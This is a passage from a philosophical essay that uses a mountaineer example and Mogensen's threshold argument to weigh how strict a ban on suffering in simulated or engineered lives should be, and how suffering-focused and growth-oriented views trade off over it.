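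Courage is less straightforward, since it seems to require fear. If danger lowered someone's pleasure from +60 to +25, she would have a strong reason to turn back and need some resolve to continue. Some people would call this courage, but others would say she had never been afraid. Stonestreet wonders whether a world that never needed compassion would be better than ours, and suspects that its inhabitants would not be recognisably human. A growth-oriented person who wants a future full of recognisable human beings could count such a world as a loss even if everyone in it were happier.

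Grief is the strongest case for allowing experiences below zero. Stonestreet explains Brady's view that a feeling can be bad in itself and still be good as a fitting response to something bad. Pearce says he would want his own death to reduce the well-being of his friends and family but not to make them suffer. The mountaineer might fall from +60 to +10 for a year if her partner died. Despite this large drop, she would still be enjoying herself slightly at the funeral, and many people would find that a poor response to the death of a friend. Someone who thinks grief ought to hurt would lose something under the ban no matter how good the engineering became.

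The designers could avoid some grief by preventing deaths. If they kept a backup of every climber, the partner could be back at base camp the next morning with no memory of the fall. Climbing would then be less dangerous, and people who value high stakes might object to that instead. But growth-oriented people generally want fewer deaths, and few would let climbers die just so that the survivors could grieve.

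### Strict views and threshold views

Suffering-focused people also disagree about how much the mountaineer's ordinary hardships matter. Strict negative utilitarians count every discomfort. Pearce includes boredom, disappointment and "even the faintest twinge of regret" that life might not be everything one dreams of. He therefore thinks negative utilitarians should want a blissful future, although they don't value bliss for its own sake. His version makes one exception, using bliss to break ties between futures with equal suffering.

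Some views are even more demanding than a ban on bad moments. The philosopher Knutsson defends the idea that no experience can be better than an undisturbed one, completely free from ache, annoyance, boredom, loneliness, regret and the like, though he claims only that this idea is hard to refute. If it is right, pleasure adds nothing to an undisturbed state. The mountaineer at +30 who longs to be back at +60 might then count as disturbed, although a classical utilitarian would say that she feels good. Pearce's gradations of pleasure rely on this sort of pull towards something better, so they might not remove everything that such a view counts as bad.

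A strict ban could also affect a large part of ordinary life. In *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding describes a pilot study in which the philosopher Thomas Metzinger asked students by phone, at random times, whether they would relive their latest experience. On average, they said no 72 per cent of the time. Metzinger admits that the data are not significant, and people may not want to relive a bus ride even if it was pleasant. But if even a third of the moments they would not relive were worse than neutral, a faithful simulation of a student's life would violate the ban for about a quarter of the waking day.

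Threshold views are less strict. Someone who sets the lexical threshold at severe suffering need not object to the cold mornings, because the mountaineer's happiness easily outweighs them.

### Mogensen's argument

Mogensen's *The weight of suffering* (*Journal of Philosophy*, 2024) contains the best-developed argument for a threshold. The conclusion is that some lives are so terrible that adding even one to the world makes it worse, however many wonderful lives are added as well. Mogensen doesn't endorse this conclusion and spends much of the paper looking for ways to avoid it.

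The argument starts from three assumptions about comparing populations. The first is that of any two populations, one is at least as good as the other. The second is that if *A* is at least as good as *B*, and *B* is at least as good as *C*, then *A* is at least as good as *C*. The third is that adding the same people to both populations doesn't change how they compare.

It also depends on the two premises introduced earlier. The first is that some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of slightly bad ones. The second is that enough slightly bad lives can outweigh any number of good ones.

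Mogensen first shows that a single tortured life must be worse than any number of slightly bad ones. Write *T* for a tortured life and *L* for a slightly bad one, and suppose the opposite: that one tortured life is at least as good as, say, 1,000 slightly bad lives. Adding a second tortured life to both sides, and then replacing the remaining tortured life on the right with another 1,000 slightly bad ones, gives

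2*T* ≽ *T* + 1,000*L* ≽ 2,000*L*,

where ≽ means "is at least as good as". Two tortured lives are therefore at least as good as 2,000 slightly bad ones. Repeating the step shows that ten billion tortured lives are at least as good as ten trillion slightly bad ones. But the first premise says that ten billion tortured lives are worse than any number of slightly bad ones, so the supposition must be false.

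Now take any existing population *X* and add any number of wonderful lives, *Y*. By the second premise, there is some number *n* of slightly bad lives that would make the whole addition a change for the worse. Replacing those *n* lives with one tortured life makes things worse still:

*X* ≻ *X* + *Y* + *nL* ≻ *X* + *Y* + *T*,

where ≻ means "is better than". Adding the wonderful lives and the one tortured life is therefore worse than adding nobody. Since *Y* could be any number of lives, no number is enough to make up for the tortured one.

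Rejecting the first assumption doesn't help much. If some populations are not comparable, the argument still shows that nothing can make up for ten billion tortured lives, and a very large future could easily contain that many. Mogensen cites an estimate of 10^28 future people. If only one in a billion billion of them had a tortured life, there would be ten billion such lives.

One can also reject the premise that enough slightly bad lives outweigh any number of good ones. Mogensen describes a theory that gives each life two scores, one for deep goods such as autonomy and meaning and one for more trivial goods, and compares the deep scores first. Suppose the mountaineer's life scores (1, 5) and a slightly bad life scores (0, −1). Adding her life and a million slightly bad ones gives a total of (1, −999,995), which still ranks above adding nobody, at (0, 0). This theory suits growth-oriented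 people who think some human achievements matter far more than minor discomforts. But if lives like hers somehow required slightly bad lives, a ban on bad lives could make these people give up achievements they value highly.

The argument concerns whole lives, so it gives no reason to object to the mountaineer's life, even with her night in the crevasse. It assumes that adding the same thing to both sides of a comparison changes nothing. This is less plausible for hours than for lives, because the value of a cold morning to the mountaineer may depend on whether she reaches the summit that afternoon. The argument therefore gives weaker support to the claim that one hour of agony is worse than any number of hours of slight boredom, and the case for banning extreme suffering within good lives needs some additional support.

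### The dispute over thresholds

The usual objection to a threshold is that suffering varies by degrees. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexicality between mild discomfort and unbearable suffering* describes the argument. Making agony slightly less intense but much longer seems to make it worse overall. After enough such steps, a very long period of mild discomfort is worse than the original agony. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, accepts this kind of conclusion and agrees with utilitarians that specks of dust in enough people's eyes would be worse than torturing one person for 50 years.

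*Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism*, another recent criticism, presents a dilemma for threshold views. If only intensity counts, then any number of people suffering just below the threshold, even a billion, is better than one person suffering just above it. A criminal who threatened to push one person over the threshold could demand that we hurt a million others almost as badly, and then ten more, and we could never refuse. If many smaller sufferings can add up to the threshold, then a tiny extra pain, such as stepping on a Lego brick, can matter more than great joy for billions of people. Whether it does might even depend on how much suffering had occurred in another galaxy.

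Aaron Bergman, whose defence of thresholds prompted the essay, replied in its comments that "barely not extreme" suffering is a misleading idea. He argues that extreme suffering feels very different from suffering that ordinary happiness could outweigh, and that it can be made less and less bad without ever becoming the ordinary kind. He compares this to starting from 1 and subtracting 1/3, then 1/9, then 1/27 and so on. The number keeps shrinking but never falls to 0.2, because the subtractions total only 1/2. He offers this as an aid to intuition, not a proof. It shows that a long series of reductions need not reach every lower level, but a critic can still ask why the reductions in suffering should shrink in this way. *Lexical views without abrupt breaks* (Vinding, 2020) uses other examples to argue that extreme suffering can have priority without a sudden jump at any one point.

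Another way to defend a threshold is to base it on a change in the sufferer. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Clarifying lexical thresholds* gives the example of suffering so intense that the person cannot consent to it. The mountaineer consents to the cold every time she sets out, but at some point during the night in the crevasse she can no longer accept what is happening, whatever she might gain from it. This makes the line less arbitrary than a point on a scale, and unlike Mogensen's argument, it applies to moments within a good life. But it doesn't by itself explain why one person past the line should outweigh a billion people just short of it.

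Mogensen thinks the biggest drawback of a threshold view is that it seems to make extinction desirable, because a long future will almost certainly contain some tortured lives. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"* replies that someone can hold a threshold view and also think that killing is very bad, or expect humanity to abolish suffering. The threshold could also be far above the misery of the child in Omelas. People with such views can therefore support expansion, but only if the ban on extreme suffering is extraordinarily reliable. They also have a practical reason to set the legal limit well below their moral threshold, since a limit at the threshold would let operators run programs whose suffering falls just short of it.

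### What the strictest ban is worth

The table compares the three bans, using the mountaineer as the example.

| Ban | Effect on the mountaineer | Cost to growth-oriented views | Suffering-focused views that would value it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No life that is bad on the whole | None | Little, except for people who want realistic wildlife or need bad lives for some other purpose | Nearly all, but few would think it enough, because it allows agony within good lives |
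| No extreme suffering | Removes the night in the crevasse | Little, except for strict realists and some researchers | All, and threshold views most of all |
| No experience below hedonic zero | Also removes the cold, fear and grief, or replaces them with weaker pleasures | None for hedonists if weaker pleasures can do the work of pain; otherwise possibly large, especially for people who think grief should hurt | Strict negative utilitarians, and others who give mild suffering extra weight |

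Judging by the table, the strictest ban is the largest concession, but many suffering reducers would give up little for what it adds to a ban on extreme suffering. That depends on how they weigh mild suffering. If removing the cold, fear and grief lowered the mountaineer's good hours from an average of 10 to 9, the extra part of the ban would prevent 250,000 points of mild suffering and sacrifice 450,000 points of happiness. A classical utilitarian would count this as a net loss of 200,000 points, and so would someone with a threshold view who weighs mild suffering and happiness equally. That person would prefer to leave the extra part out.

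Someone who gave mild suffering twice the weight of happiness would gain 50,000 points from the ban, too little to compensate the other side for losing 200,000. The gain exceeds the loss only for someone who gives mild suffering more than 2.6 times the weight of happiness. Some suffering reducers give it far more. Tomasik, for example, uses an exchange rate of about 100 for mild pain, so he would have good reason to compensate the other side.

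For a strict negative utilitarian who adds up suffering, the extra part would be the main benefit. The night in the crevasse comes to 900 points, and the mountaineer's milder hardships contain nearly 280 times as much suffering. Suffering-focused negotiators could therefore disagree sharply about what to ask for. Those with threshold views would want to use their bargaining power to get inspections and safety margins, while strict negative utilitarians would want to use it to rule out cold mornings and boredom. Pearce concedes that negative utilitarianism is a minority position, so the strict side may lose this argument.

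People who want to prevent mild suffering could still get much of what they want with little sacrifice from growth-oriented people. Wherever designers can replace mild pain with weaker pleasures and lose nothing, growth-oriented people should be glad to make the change without asking for anything in return. For the remaining cases, the parties could ban only bad moments that the person experiencing them would not accept. A mountaineer grieving for a friend, for example, could then switch off her grief whenever she liked, or keep it because she thought her friend deserved it. Designers could abuse the exception for accepted suffering by creating minds that agreed to anything, so it would have to apply only to suffering well short of the extreme.
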